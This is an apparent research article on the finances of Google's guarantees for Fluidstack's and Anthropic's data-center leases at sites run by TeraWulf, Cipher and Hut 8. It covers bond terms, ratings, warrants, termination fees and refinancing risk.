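A loan TeraWulf took out in 2021 gives a rough idea of what it might have paid without Google's guarantee. It borrowed $146 million at 11.5% and also gave the lenders shares and warrants. The Lake Mariner rate is 3.75 points lower, which saves about $120 million a year on $3.2 billion. That is slightly more than the 3.2-point reduction needed to justify the warrants TeraWulf gave Google, at their August 2025 value. But in 2021 TeraWulf was a new bitcoin miner with no data-center tenants, so some of the difference must come from its long leases rather than Google's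 guarantee.

### Why the notes were still junk

Moody's rates the notes Ba2 and Fitch rates them BB, both two steps below investment grade. Moody's *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing* briefly explains the Moody's rating. In WULF Compute's favor, it cites the long leases, Google's support and several protections for lenders. WULF Compute must repay principal on a schedule, keep a reserve for debt payments and limit further borrowing, and its income goes through a "waterfall", a fixed order of payments that puts some creditors ahead of others. The risks Moody's considered were construction, dependence on a few tenants and experience in the sector.

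Google's credit rating does little to reduce construction risk, because its guarantee of each building begins only when that building's lease does. A few weeks later, Fitch raised a similar concern about Barber Lake, another Google-backed project. It rated Cipher's $1.4 billion of notes for the project BB-, one step below the Lake Mariner notes, because of "elevated completion risk", according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025). That risk came mainly from Cipher's aggressive schedule. TeraWulf's schedule was also ambitious, as the delay to CB-5 has since shown.

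Construction cannot be the whole explanation, though. In April 2026, Hut 8 sold $3.25 billion of notes for an unfinished, Google-backed data center, and S&P and Fitch rated them BBB-, which is investment grade, according to The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25 Billion Debt at 6.192%* (2026). Hut 8's notes are due in 2042, so 15 years of rent can go toward repaying them. WULF Compute must repay its notes by October 15, 2030, when Fluidstack's leases will have about six years left.

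WULF Compute almost certainly cannot repay the notes from rent alone. If all three Fluidstack buildings paid full rent from April 2027, and WULF Compute spent the entire $570 million a year left after operating costs on interest and principal, it would still owe about $1.9 billion when the notes fell due. Rent from Core42, and from the Fluidstack buildings that open earlier, would reduce that figure somewhat, while any money TeraWulf was allowed to take out would increase it. The notes require WULF Compute to offer to buy some of them back with its spare cash, but holders who want to keep their 7.75% return may refuse.

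WULF Compute will therefore need to borrow again, and the rate will depend on how lenders view AI data centers at the time. If Fluidstack is paying its rent, this should be manageable, because the remaining leases would bring in about $3.5 billion after operating costs, well above the $1.9 billion of debt. A rating also has to allow for the possibility that in 2030 AI companies are in difficulty and few lenders are willing to replace the old debt.

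Even after a building is finished, lenders face risks that Google has not taken on. Google does not guarantee the rent of Core42, which has about 14% of the critical IT load that TeraWulf has leased to AI tenants at Lake Mariner. The landlord could also fail to keep the power or cooling running. Data-center leases commonly let tenants pay less rent or leave after serious failures, and a guarantee of the tenant's obligations does not cover rent that the tenant no longer owes. TeraWulf has much more experience with bitcoin mining than with AI tenants, which may be what Moody's meant when it mentioned sector experience.

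The 2030 maturity also benefits TeraWulf. WULF Compute can redeem the notes from October 15, 2027, by which time all the buildings should be open and Google's whole guarantee in force. It could then seek longer-term debt at a lower interest rate. At Hut 8's rate of 6.192%, interest on $3.2 billion would be about $50 million a year lower. Redeeming the notes before October 15, 2027 generally requires an extra payment to compensate investors for lost interest.

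### The Abernathy venture

Fluidstack is the tenant at Abernathy and also owns part of the joint venture that is its landlord. TeraWulf's share of the venture was 51% in its October 2025 announcement and 50.1% by the time it agreed to sell. The venture is building 168 MW of critical IT load, and Fluidstack's 25-year lease is worth about $9.5 billion, according to TeraWulf. That averages $380 million a year, or about $2.3 million per megawatt, compared with $1.9 million at Lake Mariner.

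The difference overstates how much better the Abernathy lease is for the landlord. It is a "modified gross" lease, in which the landlord typically pays some of the building's running costs out of the rent. The rent also rises every year, so the early payments, which matter most to holders of five-year notes, will be below the average.

Google's $1.3 billion guarantee at Abernathy equals about 14% of the total rent, or less than three and a half years of it, compared with almost half at Lake Mariner. The two guarantees look much more alike as shares of construction cost. TeraWulf expected to spend $8–10 million per megawatt at Abernathy, or $1.3–1.7 billion in total, so the guarantee there equals 77–97% of the cost. The amount Google guaranteed seems to depend more on how much the developer needs to borrow than on how much the tenant owes. At Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy, the notes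 almost exactly equaled the guarantee.

TeraWulf did not give Google any new warrants this time, but the guarantee may have had a cost in some other form. The accounts of the borrower, Flash Compute, list $448.2 million of deferred charges, the same heading under which TeraWulf recorded the cost of Google's guarantee at Lake Mariner. The owners contributed $798.2 million in total, exactly $350 million more than the deferred charges, which suggests that someone contributed the deferred item instead of cash. That item could be the value the venture assigned to Google's support or to some other part of the deal that Fluidstack brought. The accounts don't explain it, so $448.2 million may not be the price of the guarantee.

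### The Abernathy notes

Flash Compute priced its notes on December 18, 2025. TeraWulf (2025) credited the support of "a leading global hyperscale partner" without naming Google. Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025) named Google and put the offering at $1.28 billion of five-year notes.

TeraWulf's first filing about the sale gave 7.25% as the issue price. An issue price is a percentage of a bond's face value and is normally close to 100%, so 7.25% could only sensibly be the interest rate. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Joint Venture Completes $1.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2025) confirms this, describing "7.250% senior secured notes due 2030". Flash Compute's accounts also fit a 7.25% rate. They show $23.3 million of interest for the first three months of 2026, excluding the gradual write-off of issue costs. At 7.25% a year, that implies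 a debt of about $1.286 billion, which matches Bloomberg's figure and rounds to the $1.3 billion in the announcements.

| | Lake Mariner | Abernathy |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | WULF Compute | Flash Compute |
| Notes | $3.2 billion | about $1.29 billion |
| Interest rate | 7.75% | 7.25% |
| Yearly interest | $248 million | about $93 million |
| Value of one percentage point | $32 million a year | about $13 million a year |
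| Maturity | 2030 | 2030 |
| Google's guarantee | $3.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Average yearly rent from Fluidstack | $670 million | $380 million |
| Length of Fluidstack's leases | 10 years | 25 years |

The second issue's interest rate was half a percentage point lower, which saves Flash Compute about $6 million a year. TeraWulf attributed the lower rate to rising demand for AI computing and better market terms. Investors had probably also become more comfortable with Google's guarantees. In November, Cipher had paid only 7.125% despite its lower Fitch rating, so the first borrower may have paid more because the structure was new or because investors were nervous that October.

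### Construction money at Abernathy

Flash Compute's accounts also show how much such a project depends on borrowed cash before it earns anything. At the end of March 2026, Flash Compute had spent or owed $412 million on the data center and held about $1.04 billion of unrestricted cash. The total of $1.45 billion would be enough to build 168 MW at up to $8.6 million per megawatt, which is in the lower half of TeraWulf's estimated range. Flash Compute had another $226 million of restricted cash, probably including reserves for interest, since it had no rent to pay investors with.

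Its operating expenses for the quarter were $11.2 million, all of it lease expense. It paid none of that in cash during the quarter, but its balance sheet shows a lease liability of $453 million, so in later years it will owe lease payments as well as payments on the notes. It earned $11.9 million in interest on its idle cash, which covered about half of the interest it owed on the notes. That income will shrink as it spends the cash on construction.

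The pace of work was a greater concern. TeraWulf planned to start commissioning the data center in the second half of 2026. At $8–10 million per megawatt, Flash Compute still had $0.9–1.3 billion to spend after March, and it had paid out only $146 million in the previous three months. To finish by the end of the year, it would have had to spend two to three times as fast. Spending often rises sharply when expensive electrical and cooling equipment arrives, so the slow spending so far doesn't prove that the project was late.

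### The sale of TeraWulf's stake

The group led by Fluidstack agreed in July 2026 to pay $450 million for TeraWulf's 50.1% stake. TeraWulf (2026) announced the sale to investors together with the Anthropic lease in Kentucky. The sale would supply almost half of the money TeraWulf itself plans to put into the Kentucky project.

The price implies a value of about $900 million for all of Flash Compute's equity. In its accounts for the end of March, the equity was $766 million and TeraWulf's share was $384 million, so TeraWulf was to receive about 17% more than the book value of its share. But the book value includes the unexplained deferred charges, without which total equity would have been $318 million.

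Google's guarantee should remain in force after the sale. It supports Fluidstack's lease with the joint venture, which is still the landlord whoever owns its shares. The contract could contain a change-of-ownership clause, but a sale to the tenant's own group is unlikely to have surprised Google, which was already guaranteeing Fluidstack's rent at several sites.

The noteholders will depend on the guarantee more than before. While TeraWulf was a part owner, it had its own money at stake and therefore a reason to find another tenant if Fluidstack failed. If Fluidstack's group is the sole owner, the tenant and the landlord could get into financial trouble together. There could also be a conflict of interest if the landlord has to notify Google of a default, as at Lake Mariner, because a landlord controlled by Fluidstack would be reporting Fluidstack's own default. Noteholders would want the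 collateral agent to have the power to notify Google instead.

Investors have accepted a similar arrangement in Indiana. Fluidstack owns 49.9% of the parent of a planned 430 MW project there, and a company related to the investment firm Coatue owns the rest. With Google guaranteeing the lease, the project sold $5.7 billion of notes at 6.25%, according to New Project Media's *Data center start-up Potentia behind 2.1 GW Indiana project*. The rate was one percentage point lower than the rate Flash Compute had paid four months earlier.

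### What the notes may have been worth in 2026

Investors in the Indiana sale in April 2026 accepted a 6.25% return on a Google-backed project. At that return, and with about four and a half years left, WULF Compute's 7.75% notes would have been worth roughly $106 per $100 of face value, and Flash Compute's 7.25% notes about $104. Actual prices were probably lower, because WULF Compute can redeem its notes from October 2027 and both companies must repay some principal before 2030.

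MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here's Why* (2026), which summarizes a Forbes article, reports that by the fall developers and neoclouds had sold $37 billion of junk bonds for US data centers in 2026, more than four times the 2025 total. It also reports that yields had reached double digits as the price of riskier AI companies' debt fell. It gives no prices for the Lake Mariner or Abernathy notes. If investors had demanded a 10% yield on them too, WULF Compute's notes would have dropped to about $93 per $100 of face value and Flash Compute's to about $91.

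A fall that large seems unlikely for notes with Google's support, especially at Lake Mariner, where Fluidstack had started paying rent. The price of existing notes does not change the interest either company pays on them, but it affects the rate on new borrowing. TeraWulf would soon see that effect, because it was preparing to launch its $5 billion bond sale for Kentucky within days, as The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026) reported on December 4.

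## Google's guarantees for Cipher and Hut 8

In 2025, Google also guaranteed Fluidstack's obligations to two other bitcoin miners, Cipher Mining and Hut 8. Cipher, since renamed Cipher Digital, has a contract much like the one at Lake Mariner, with some changes that favor Google. Hut 8's guarantee covers a much larger share of the rent, but the company announced it without publishing the contract.

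### Cipher's lease at Barber Lake

Cipher signed its lease with Fluidstack on September 24, 2025 and announced it the next day. Fluidstack leased 168 MW of critical IT load for ten years at Barber Lake, a 250-acre site in Colorado City, Texas. Cipher expected about $3 billion in rent (Cipher Mining, 2025), or roughly $1.8 million per megawatt per year, slightly less than TeraWulf gets at Lake Mariner. Two five-year extensions would bring the total to $7 billion, according to *Google backs $3 billion deal with Bitcoin miner* (Weiss, 2025).

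Google guaranteed $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations, about 47% of the rent and almost the same share as at Lake Mariner. In return, Google received penny warrants for about 5.4% of Cipher.

Two months later, Fluidstack leased another 39 MW at the site. Cipher Mining's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025) gives September 2026 as the target for delivering the first 168 MW and January 2027 for the rest. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each phase when that phase opens, but the lease ends ten years after the first opening, so the extra capacity will earn rent for slightly less than ten years. Google agreed to a higher termination fee once Cipher has delivered the first phase, but the filing does not give the amount.

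### What happens if Fluidstack defaults at Barber Lake

Law Insider's *Recognition Agreement* (2025) reproduces the September contract. At Barber Lake, as at Lake Mariner, Fluidstack's insolvency or a formal default on its rent triggers Google's guarantee. Google's 30-day verification period at Lake Mariner starts as soon as it receives notice of the default, but at Barber Lake, Cipher and Google first have 90 days to agree on a replacement tenant.

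The replacement would take Fluidstack's place in both the lease and the recognition agreement, so Google would presumably guarantee the new tenant's rent too. That might satisfy Cipher's lenders. But Google can reject any candidate, and 90 days is not long to find a company that wants at least 168 MW, especially if Fluidstack failed because demand for AI computing was weak.

If the search fails, Google owes the rent for those 90 days and then has 30 days to verify the default and choose among the same options it has at Lake Mariner. As at Lake Mariner, Google can pay the termination fee during the first six years only if the building is less than half equipped.

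Because of the search, lenders could wait up to about 180 days after the default for the fee to be paid, compared with about 90 at Lake Mariner. Fluidstack's rent on the first phase averages $25 million a month, and Google becomes liable for rent from the search period only once the search has failed. Cipher's borrowing subsidiary must keep a reserve for debt payments, which should help it through the delay.

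Google would also get a discount. If it takes over the lease, it pays a modified rent set out in an unpublished schedule, and it owes the lower of the normal and discounted rents for the 90-day search. At Lake Mariner, Google would apparently take over Fluidstack's rent unchanged, but with a right to leave early, which it also has at Barber Lake.

Lenders could probably tolerate a fairly large discount on the rent. Rent on the first phase averages $300 million a year, and interest on the $1.4 billion of notes Cipher first sold for the project is about $100 million a year. Google's rent could be about two-thirds lower and still cover that interest, ignoring operating costs and repayments of principal. A large discount would still make it harder for Cipher to refinance the notes.

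As at Lake Mariner, the contract caps Google's liability only if Google pays the fee, and the announced $1.4 billion does not appear in the published text.

### When the Barber Lake guarantee starts

The contract has been in force since September 24, 2025, and nothing in its published text postpones Google's duties until the building opens. If Fluidstack became insolvent during construction, Google could opt for the fee, because the building would contain few or no computers. The unpublished fee schedule would determine how much Google owed, which may be nothing.

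Some evidence suggests that Google's guarantees generally start when a building is finished. 张's *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单* cites a report by The Information that Google had guaranteed leases at about ten projects, but that none of the guarantees had taken effect because the sites were unfinished. The report dates from the summer of 2026 and may have missed the CB-3 guarantee at Lake Mariner, which began on July 13. Cipher's lenders also hold a pledge of Google's warrants until the first phase is complete, which would make most sense if they had little other support from Google before then.

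### The contract for Abernathy

Google used nearly the same terms for TeraWulf's joint venture at Abernathy. TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement*, dated two days after Cipher's contract, includes the 90-day search and the discounted rent. At Abernathy, though, Google may decline shares in the landlord after paying the termination fee, whereas at Barber Lake it receives them automatically.

The Abernathy contract also lets Google monitor the tenant, Fluidstack, more closely. Fluidstack and the landlord must tell Google immediately about any late payment, even if Fluidstack still has time to fix it. They must also try to give Google a live view of a custodial account. These terms reduce the conflict of interest that would arise if Fluidstack's group bought TeraWulf's share of the landlord.

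### Google's warrants in Cipher

Google's warrants cover 24,178,576 Cipher shares. Unlike TeraWulf, Cipher promised Google a minimum value for the warrants. If those shares are worth less than $435 million just before Google can first exercise the warrants, Cipher must make up the difference with more shares, cash or both. The minimum was $430 million before the lease grew.

That minimum works out to about $18 a share. If Cipher's stock is above that price when the exercise period begins, Google keeps the gain and Cipher owes nothing. If the stock is at $5, Google's original shares would be worth $121 million, and Cipher would have to issue about 63 million more or pay $314 million in cash. The promise would therefore hurt Cipher's other shareholders most after the stock had already fallen.

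Cipher paid more than TeraWulf relative to the size of its guarantee. Its $435 million payment equals 31% of the original $1.4 billion guarantee, while TeraWulf's warrants were worth about 16% of its guarantee in August 2025, by a rough estimate. Cipher may have had less bargaining power, or Google may have asked for more after seeing how investors reacted to the first deal. The larger guarantee for the extra 39 MW seems to have cost Cipher very little, since the minimum rose by only $5 million.

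### Cipher's notes

Cipher's subsidiary Cipher Compute sold $1.4 billion of 7.125% notes on November 13, 2025, and another $333 million of the same notes on November 24, according to Davis Polk's *Cipher Compute $1.733 billion notes offerings and data center expansion*. The second sale helped pay for the additional 39 MW. Interest on the combined $1.733 billion is about $123 million a year.

Cipher Compute's *Indenture* (2025), the contract with noteholders, lets the company borrow for an expansion only if a qualifying company guarantees the project, and the new debt cannot exceed the amount guaranteed. If Cipher sold the additional notes under this rule, Google's guarantee must have grown by at least $333 million, to $1.73 billion or more. But the increase applies only after Cipher delivers the first phase. Until then, holders of $1.733 billion of notes share a guarantee meant for $1.4 billion.

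If Google paid the termination fee, the indenture would require Cipher Compute to use it to redeem notes, so the company could not keep the money for a new building or pass it to its parent. The lenders' security excludes the shares in the landlord that Google would receive, which Cipher Compute has already pledged to Google. After a payment, Google would therefore have a secure claim to its stake in the company, and the lenders would have less debt left to recover.

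The notes mature in 2030, long before the lease ends, so Cipher Compute will probably have to refinance much of the debt, as TeraWulf's subsidiary will. Cipher Compute must repay some principal on a schedule and offer half of its excess cash to noteholders each year.

### Hut 8's lease at River Bend

On December 17, 2025, Fluidstack leased 245 MW from Hut 8 at River Bend in Louisiana. The 15-year lease is worth $7.0 billion, or $17.7 billion if Fluidstack uses every renewal option, according to Hut 8 (2025). It is a triple-net lease, in which the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

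Hut 8 builds and owns the data center, and Fluidstack leases it and runs the computers for Anthropic, according to Bitcoin Magazine. Google seems more concerned about Anthropic than about Fluidstack. When its executives assess a guarantee, they look beyond Fluidstack's leases and consider whether the final customer might fail, according to 张.

Anthropic and Hut 8 also have an option to develop up to 1,050 MW together at other Hut 8 sites. Fluidstack has a right of first offer on up to 1,000 MW more at River Bend, so Hut 8 must offer that capacity to Fluidstack before looking for other tenants. The announcements do not extend Google's guarantee to either expansion.

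### What Google guarantees at River Bend

Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025) describes Google's guarantee as covering "all rent and certain other financial obligations" under the lease. Hut 8's press release adds that the guarantee lasts for the 15-year base term and includes "pass-through obligations", which are probably the operating costs that Fluidstack must pay under a triple-net lease. If the guarantee is as broad as it sounds, it covers at least $7.0 billion. At Lake Mariner and Barber Lake, Google guaranteed less than half of the rent.

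The filing includes the press release and an investor presentation but not the contract. It does not define a default or specify how long Google has to respond or whether Google can pay a fee to end the lease. Alphabet can end some of its guarantees with a termination payment, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). If River Bend has a similar clause, Google might owe Hut 8 much less than 15 years of rent. Hut 8 gives no separate dollar cap or start date for the guarantee, although a guarantee of the lease term probably starts when the term does.

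The 8-K does not mention any payment to Google either. Google may have received a fee or shares that Hut 8 did not describe there, or it may have given the guarantee mainly to sell chips. According to 张, Google calculates that future sales of its AI chips will bring in far more than the guarantees could cost. Those estimates come from people familiar with Google's decisions and depend on demand for the chips holding up.

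### Hut 8's notes

In April 2026, a Hut 8 subsidiary sold $3.25 billion of River Bend notes at 6.192%. Unlike TeraWulf's and Cipher's notes, they are investment grade. Google's guarantee of the full rent probably helped them get that rating, because S&P rates Alphabet AA+ and Moody's rates it Aa2. The 2042 maturity probably helped too.

Rent rises by 3% a year. If all of the $7.0 billion is rent, Fluidstack will pay about $376 million in the first year and $569 million in the last. Interest on the notes will start at about $201 million a year. Equal annual payments of about $339 million would repay the debt, with interest, over 15 years. Hut 8's repayment schedule may differ, but the rent looks like enough to repay the notes without refinancing. This is a major advantage over the five-year notes at Lake Mariner and Barber Lake.

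Hut 8 also did more to reassure lenders about construction. It hired the engineering company Jacobs to design, build and test the data center, and Jacobs ordered the equipment from Vertiv as a complete system, according to King & Spalding. Because one contractor is responsible for the whole job, Hut 8 has fewer gaps to manage between separate suppliers, though the project could still be late.

River Bend's notes total about $13.3 million per megawatt, versus $8.4 million at Barber Lake. River Bend's buildings may cost more, or Hut 8 may have covered a smaller share of the cost with its own money. The larger guarantee would make lenders more comfortable with that much debt.

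### Further guarantees in 2026

In April 2026, Fluidstack and its partner, Next Frontier, sold $5.7 billion of notes for their Google-backed project in Sullivan County, Indiana. That debt also came to about $13.3 million per megawatt. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Meridian Arc HoldCo’s US$5.7 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2026) reports that the notes mature in 2031. They were the largest high-yield bond for a data center at the time, according to Cahill (2026).

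The Indiana notes paid 6.25%, only slightly more than Hut 8's investment-grade notes. But investors usually want more interest on longer loans, so the small gap in rates understates the difference in credit quality. The companies have not announced the size of Google's guarantee, the length of the lease or what Google received in return.

In the summer, Nexus Data Centers was still negotiating a larger deal, seeking $15 billion from banks led by Morgan Stanley to build a campus for Anthropic in Hubbard, Texas. 第一财经's *谷歌担保背书 Anthropic得州数据中心正洽谈融资150 亿美元* (2026) reports that Google would guarantee Anthropic's payments under four leases and a contract for electricity from the campus's own gas plant. Including electricity makes sense because lenders would be financing the 1.6-gigawatt plant along with the data center. According to one person familiar with the talks, the guarantee would be only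 as large as the banks required.

Google was expected to receive about 20% of the project, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Google is backstopping a $15 billion loan*. This would be a direct stake in the data center and power plant, unlike the warrants in TeraWulf and Cipher, and Google would get it even without a default.

Nexus also arranged about $1.3 billion from the credit manager Eagle Point. This is mezzanine debt, which ranks behind the senior debt for repayment and usually carries a higher interest rate. 凤凰网's *Anthropic德州数据中心获13亿私募贷，规模一年翻近9倍* (2026) describes Google as guaranteeing the senior debt itself, but the more detailed account from 第一财经 describes a guarantee of Anthropic's payments. Either way, Eagle Point would probably be much less protected than the banks. Its loan is nearly a tenth of the $14 billion it manages.

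Reports in August described Google's support for Nexus as agreed, but BTW Media noted that nobody had disclosed a signed financing agreement. Nexus might later replace the bank loan with junk bonds. It would need a credit rating first, and would then probably have to publish more about the guarantee, at least to investors.

### The disclosed guarantees

This table lists the guarantees that can be matched to a particular site. Capacity figures are for critical IT load, and those for Lake Mariner are the latest.

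| Date | Developer and site | Tenant | MW | Amount guaranteed | Lease | Payment to Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 13, 2025 | TeraWulf, Lake Mariner (CB-3 and CB-4) | Fluidstack | 210 | $1.8 billion | 10 years | Warrants for 41.0 million shares |
| August 18, 2025 | TeraWulf, Lake Mariner (CB-5) | Fluidstack | 168 | $1.4 billion | 10 years | Warrants for 32.5 million shares |
| September 25, 2025 | Cipher, Barber Lake (first phase) | Fluidstack | 168 | $1.4 billion | 10 years | Warrants for 24.2 million shares, with a minimum value of $430 million |
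| October 28, 2025 | TeraWulf and Fluidstack, Abernathy | Fluidstack | 168 | $1.3 billion | 25 years | No new TeraWulf warrants; any other payment undisclosed |
| November 20, 2025 | Cipher, Barber Lake (second phase) | Fluidstack | 39 | Undisclosed; probably at least $333 million | Just under 10 years | Minimum value of warrants raised to $435 million |
| December 17, 2025 | Hut 8, River Bend | Fluidstack | 245 | All rent ($7.0 billion) and some other costs | 15 years | Undisclosed |
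| April 2026 | Fluidstack and Next Frontier, Sullivan County | Probably Fluidstack | 430 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| July 2026 (reported talks) | Nexus, Hubbard | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; covers rent and power | Undisclosed | About 20% of the project expected |
| November 4, 2026 | TeraWulf, Hawesville | Anthropic | 401 | No total announced; rent is about $19 billion | 20 years | Cash fee |

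The list was nearly complete in September 2025. Google had guaranteed $6.5 billion of rent by then, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026), and Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy account for $5.9 billion of that. The public record has since become much less complete. The ten or so projects that The Information counted in the summer of 2026 had about 2.4 gigawatts of capacity, while the five sites in the table with signed guarantees by then have about 1.4. Different ways of measuring capacity may explain some of the gap, but several projects are probably missing from the list.

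Alphabet reported $48.0 billion of signed guarantees at the end of September 2026, according to Sean, but did not name the developers or tenants. The signed guarantees in the table with known or estimated amounts total only about $13 billion. Alphabet had also promised, but not yet signed, other guarantees, including $10.0 billion for Crux AI, its computing venture with Blackstone.

Some of the missing guarantees may be for Anthropic's own leases. By June 2026 Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease data centers and had discussed getting Google's support for them, according to Texas Guardian's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*.

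## Google's November 2026 guarantee of Anthropic's rent in Kentucky

Google agreed on November 4, 2026 to guarantee Anthropic's leases at TeraWulf's campus in Hawesville, Kentucky. Anthropic will pay about $19 billion in rent there over 20 years, more than Fluidstack is due to pay at Lake Mariner and Abernathy combined. The guarantee will start only once TeraWulf finishes the buildings, and TeraWulf expects it to end in 2028, perhaps within months of starting.

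### The site and the leases

TeraWulf bought the site from Century Aluminum, and a smelter ran there from 1969 to 2022, according to ServerNews' *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* (2026). ServerNews gives the site's area as about 320 hectares (790 acres), so the 250 acres in other reports probably refer only to the data-center campus. It gives the campus's capacity as 480 MW, which presumably includes power for cooling, since Anthropic has leased 401 MW of critical IT load and the ratio of the two is almost the same as at Lake Mariner.

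TeraWulf announced the leases on July 6, 2026. Skibell (2026) noted in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* that the site had drawn pushback. The campus has three buildings, each with several data halls, and Anthropic starts paying rent on each hall when TeraWulf hands it over. On the current schedule, the 20-year terms will end in 2047 or 2048. Anthropic can extend them twice, by five years each time, which could keep it there until 2057 or 2058, according to 智东西.

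The rent averages $950 million a year. TeraWulf's total revenue was $76.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes, so the rent would be about three times the company's annualized revenue.

### What the campus will cost

Moadel reports that TeraWulf estimates development costs of $4–4.5 billion, or $10.0–11.2 million per megawatt of critical IT load, compared with about $8.9 million at Lake Mariner in New York. Seattle DJC's *Fluor to build $4B data campus* (2026) uses the lower figure for the total. Anthropic's rent per megawatt is also higher. A year's average rent equals 21–24% of the construction cost in Kentucky and about 20% in New York.

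The engineering company Fluor will design and build all three buildings and buy the equipment under one turnkey contract. It had permission to start limited work in March 2026, eight months before TeraWulf announced the full contract. Hut 8 made a similar arrangement with Jacobs at River Bend. A turnkey contractor often accepts some of the cost of delays and overruns, but TeraWulf's lenders would need to see the contract to know how much Fluor has accepted.

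The construction estimate does not include Anthropic's computers. ServerNews reports that Anthropic has ordered a million of Google's AI chips directly from the chipmaker Broadcom. Such purchases leave Anthropic with less cash for rent, but they also give it a strong reason to keep paying, because it can't make money from the chips without a building to run them in. A company in financial trouble would probably give up an empty data center before one full of its own equipment.

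TeraWulf launched about $5.25 billion of bonds in December. With $1 billion of its own money, the total would be $6.25 billion, which is $1.75–2.25 billion more than the construction estimate. Part of the difference is interest, which TeraWulf will owe for about 18 months before the last building opens. At 8%, that would be about $630 million. Fees and other issue costs might add $170 million if they were proportional to those at Lake Mariner.

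That leaves roughly $1.0–1.5 billion. Some of it may be for a reserve to cover interest payments. Some may be for power infrastructure, which the bonds will also fund but TeraWulf may not have included in its estimate. According to ServerNews, TeraWulf was seeking only $3.5 billion of debt in July, although Faisal says that amount was for the first phases.

Lenders would provide $5.25 billion, or 84% of the total. That is about $13.1 million per megawatt, close to the $13.3 million that lenders provided at both River Bend and Sullivan County. Per megawatt, the Kentucky debt is large compared with the bonds for Lake Mariner or Barber Lake, but typical of the Google-backed projects of 2026.

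### Borrowing before the bond sale

In March 2026, before announcing a tenant for its Hawesville site, TeraWulf arranged a $500 million bridge loan for the project. Its subsidiary Raylan Data could borrow the money in installments and had to repay it within 364 days. According to TeraWulf's filing, the loan agreement names another subsidiary, Justified DataPower, as "Real Estate Guarantor", which suggests that the lenders also had a claim on the land. Morgan Stanley, which is leading the bond sale, acted as the lenders' agent.

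The loan's interest rate was 2.75 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for short-term dollar lending. The Energy Mag's *Terawulf Adds $500M Bridge Loan for Kentucky AI Data Center* (2026) put the total rate at roughly 8%. That implies a SOFR above 5%, which looks too high for March 2026, so the actual rate was probably lower. TeraWulf also had to keep at least $100 million in cash or money it could quickly obtain.

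The parent company, TeraWulf, could not have replaced $950 million a year of missing rent from its own resources for long. At the end of March, its liabilities of $7.1 billion slightly exceeded its assets of $7.0 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Reports Q1 2026 Results and New Revolving Credit Facility* (2026). The liabilities included about $1.06 billion for Google's warrants, which TeraWulf will settle in shares. Without the warrants, assets would have exceeded liabilities by just under $1 billion.

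In April, TeraWulf sold 54.5 million shares at $19 each. The sale raised about $1.04 billion to build at Hawesville, repay the bridge loan, buy other sites and cover general expenses, 智东西 reports. By November 4, the stock had fallen to $11.70, and TeraWulf would have had to sell about 89 million shares to raise the same amount.

### The three credit support agreements

Google's guarantee is in three contracts, one for each building, which TeraWulf calls "credit support agreements". TeraWulf, Raylan Data and Justified DataPower signed them with Anthropic and Google. TeraWulf had already said in July that a party with an investment-grade credit profile was backing the lease, according to Techzine's *TeraWulf signs AI mega-deal with Anthropic*. TeraWulf therefore seems to have expected Google's support, or something like it, when it signed with Anthropic.

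The procedure resembles the one at Lake Mariner. If Anthropic fails to pay or goes bankrupt, and Google receives the required notice, Google can pay the overdue rent and replace Anthropic as the tenant. 智东西 reports that under certain conditions Google can instead pay a termination fee, and then has the right to acquire shares in Raylan Data. Lenders would usually prefer to have Google as the tenant, so those conditions matter to them.

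Google's guarantee covers only the tenant's leases, as it does at Lake Mariner. ServerNews mistakenly says Google would take responsibility for TeraWulf's debt if TeraWulf could not pay.

The guarantee may cover only part of what Anthropic owes under the leases. 财联社's *谷歌将为TeraWulf项目中部分Anthropic义务提供兜底担保* (2026) describes it as covering part of Anthropic's lease or performance obligations. Hut 8, by contrast, announced that Google was guaranteeing all of the rent at River Bend.

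TeraWulf has not announced a maximum amount for the guarantee. Google would owe nearly all of the $19 billion in rent only if it took over all three leases at the start and had no right to leave early. Google had that right at Lake Mariner.

The termination fees are probably closer to a practical limit. If they matched the developer's first bonds, as Google's earlier guarantees for TeraWulf and Cipher did, they would peak at about $5.25 billion, or five and a half years of average rent. Alphabet may later disclose a better figure. The $48.0 billion of signed guarantees it reported for the end of September excludes Hawesville because Google had not yet signed these agreements.

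### When the guarantee starts and ends

Google's guarantee for each building starts when rent begins on that building's last data hall. Anthropic may therefore pay rent on most of a building for weeks or months before the guarantee starts, as Fluidstack seems to have done at CB-3. TeraWulf expects to deliver the buildings in phases from late 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. In July it expected the whole campus to be running by early 2028, so the schedule may have slipped slightly.

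The guarantee ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, according to Faisal's summary of a Financial Times report. Faisal does not say which ratings count as strong. If Google required BBB+, for example, Anthropic would have to be rated two notches above the investment-grade minimum before the three months began.

The main dates are:

- March 2026: TeraWulf arranges the bridge loan, and Fluor starts limited work.
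- July 6, 2026: TeraWulf announces Anthropic's leases.
- November 4, 2026: TeraWulf announces Google's guarantee and the full contract with Fluor.
- December 7, 2026: TeraWulf launches five-year bonds.
- Second half of 2027: TeraWulf expects to deliver the first capacity.
- Late 2027 to June 2028: Google's guarantee starts, one building at a time.
- 2028: TeraWulf expects Anthropic to meet the rating condition, which would end the guarantee.
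- December 2031: The bonds mature, if the sale closes promptly.
- 2047–2048: Anthropic's leases end unless it extends them.

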